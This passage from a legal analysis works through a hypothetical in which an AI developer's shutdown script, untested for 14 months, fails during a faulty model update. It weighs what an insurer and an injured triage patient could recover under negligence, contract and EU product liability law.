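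Matheson advises medical companies to settle who can change each safety-critical digital element, who reviews its performance and who decides when to repair it. Asking the same three questions would reveal many of the gaps in the hosted-model example. For instance, the developer can change the login service, but the insurer may be the only one to notice that its shutdown script no longer works.

The supplier will usually want to cap what it owes. If the cap is a year's fees of $500,000 and the loss is $10 million, the insurer bears 95 per cent of it. Such caps bind only the companies that agree to them. Under the EU Directive, no contract can limit what an injured person may claim.

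### A shutdown path last tested 14 months ago

Suppose the developer's shutdown script passed a full test 14 months before an incident. Eight months before the incident, engineers replaced the login service that the script depended on. The incident begins when a faulty update makes the model unreliable. The insurer's AI agents start paying out $10,000 a minute on false claims, and a hospital's triage software, which uses the same model, starts ranking patients wrongly.

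The developer decides at once to shut down the service, which should take 25 minutes. The script can't log in, so the shutdown takes three hours. In the second hour, the triage software sends a patient with a heart attack to the back of the queue, and the delay causes lasting injury.

#### Was 14 months too long?

Under an absolute duty, the time since the last test would not matter, because the script did not work. In negligence, 14 months without a test is not automatically too long. At the failure rate used for the example control earlier, a mechanical control would have about a 5 per cent chance of having broken in that time. If the developer made 500 changes a year and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking the script, the chance that the script had broken would be about 44 per cent.

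A claimant could argue that the developer replaced the login service and did not test the script afterwards. A test then would have found the fault eight months before the incident. The developer would find it hard to argue that a test was too expensive, given how much harm a failed shutdown could do. The claimant could also point out that EU financial firms must test their continuity plans at least yearly. Being two months late by that standard is a weak argument on its own, since the chance of a broken script would already have been about 39 per cent after 12 months.

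#### What can the insurer recover?

The insurer loses $1.8 million in three hours. A working script would have taken 25 minutes, so the insurer would have lost $250,000 anyway. The failed shutdown therefore caused at most $1.55 million of the loss. That figure is open to dispute because the insurer could have stopped its own agents sooner. If it had also neglected its own cut-off, a court might reduce the award or find that the insurer caused most of the loss.

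The insurer's best claim is under the contract. If the developer promised a ten-minute shutdown, it broke that promise regardless of when the control was last tested. If the contract doesn't cover shutdown, the insurer may recover nothing for the delay, though it might have a separate claim over the faulty update.

#### What can the patient recover?

If the EU Directive applies, the patient may not need to mention the failed shutdown. The faulty update probably made the model or the triage software defective, and the maker is liable for that defect even if it tested its shutdown every week. The failed shutdown would matter more if the model had no defect, for example if criminals had stolen a customer's login and used the model to attack someone.

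To win a negligence claim, the patient would have to show that closing the service in time would have led to better care, which depends on the hospital's fallback. If the nurses had a checklist and had practised using it, they would probably have recognised the heart attack. If they had neither, the patient might have waited just as long without the AI, although the hospital might then be negligent itself.

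| Claim | Importance of the missed test | How settled the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute duty | None | Settled where such a duty applies; Britain has removed most civil claims |
| Negligence | Central | Principles settled; how often an AI developer must test is not |
| Published promise (US) | Central if the developer promised tests | Principle settled; applying it to an AI safety policy is not |
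| EU product liability, patient | Small | Text fairly clear; too new for court rulings on AI |
| EU product liability, insurer | None | Settled by the text, which excludes companies |
| Contract, insurer | Depends on the wording | Principles settled; the amount may be capped |

Probably no court has yet ruled on an AI shutdown control that failed for lack of upkeep. The EU Directive won't lead to such a case soon. If a developer tested its shutdown control on the day the new rules first covered its product, a 14-month gap between tests could not occur before February 2028. By then, the EU AI Act's stop requirement should apply to high-risk systems such as those used for emergency triage, and a patient could cite a broken stop control as grounds for presuming a defect.
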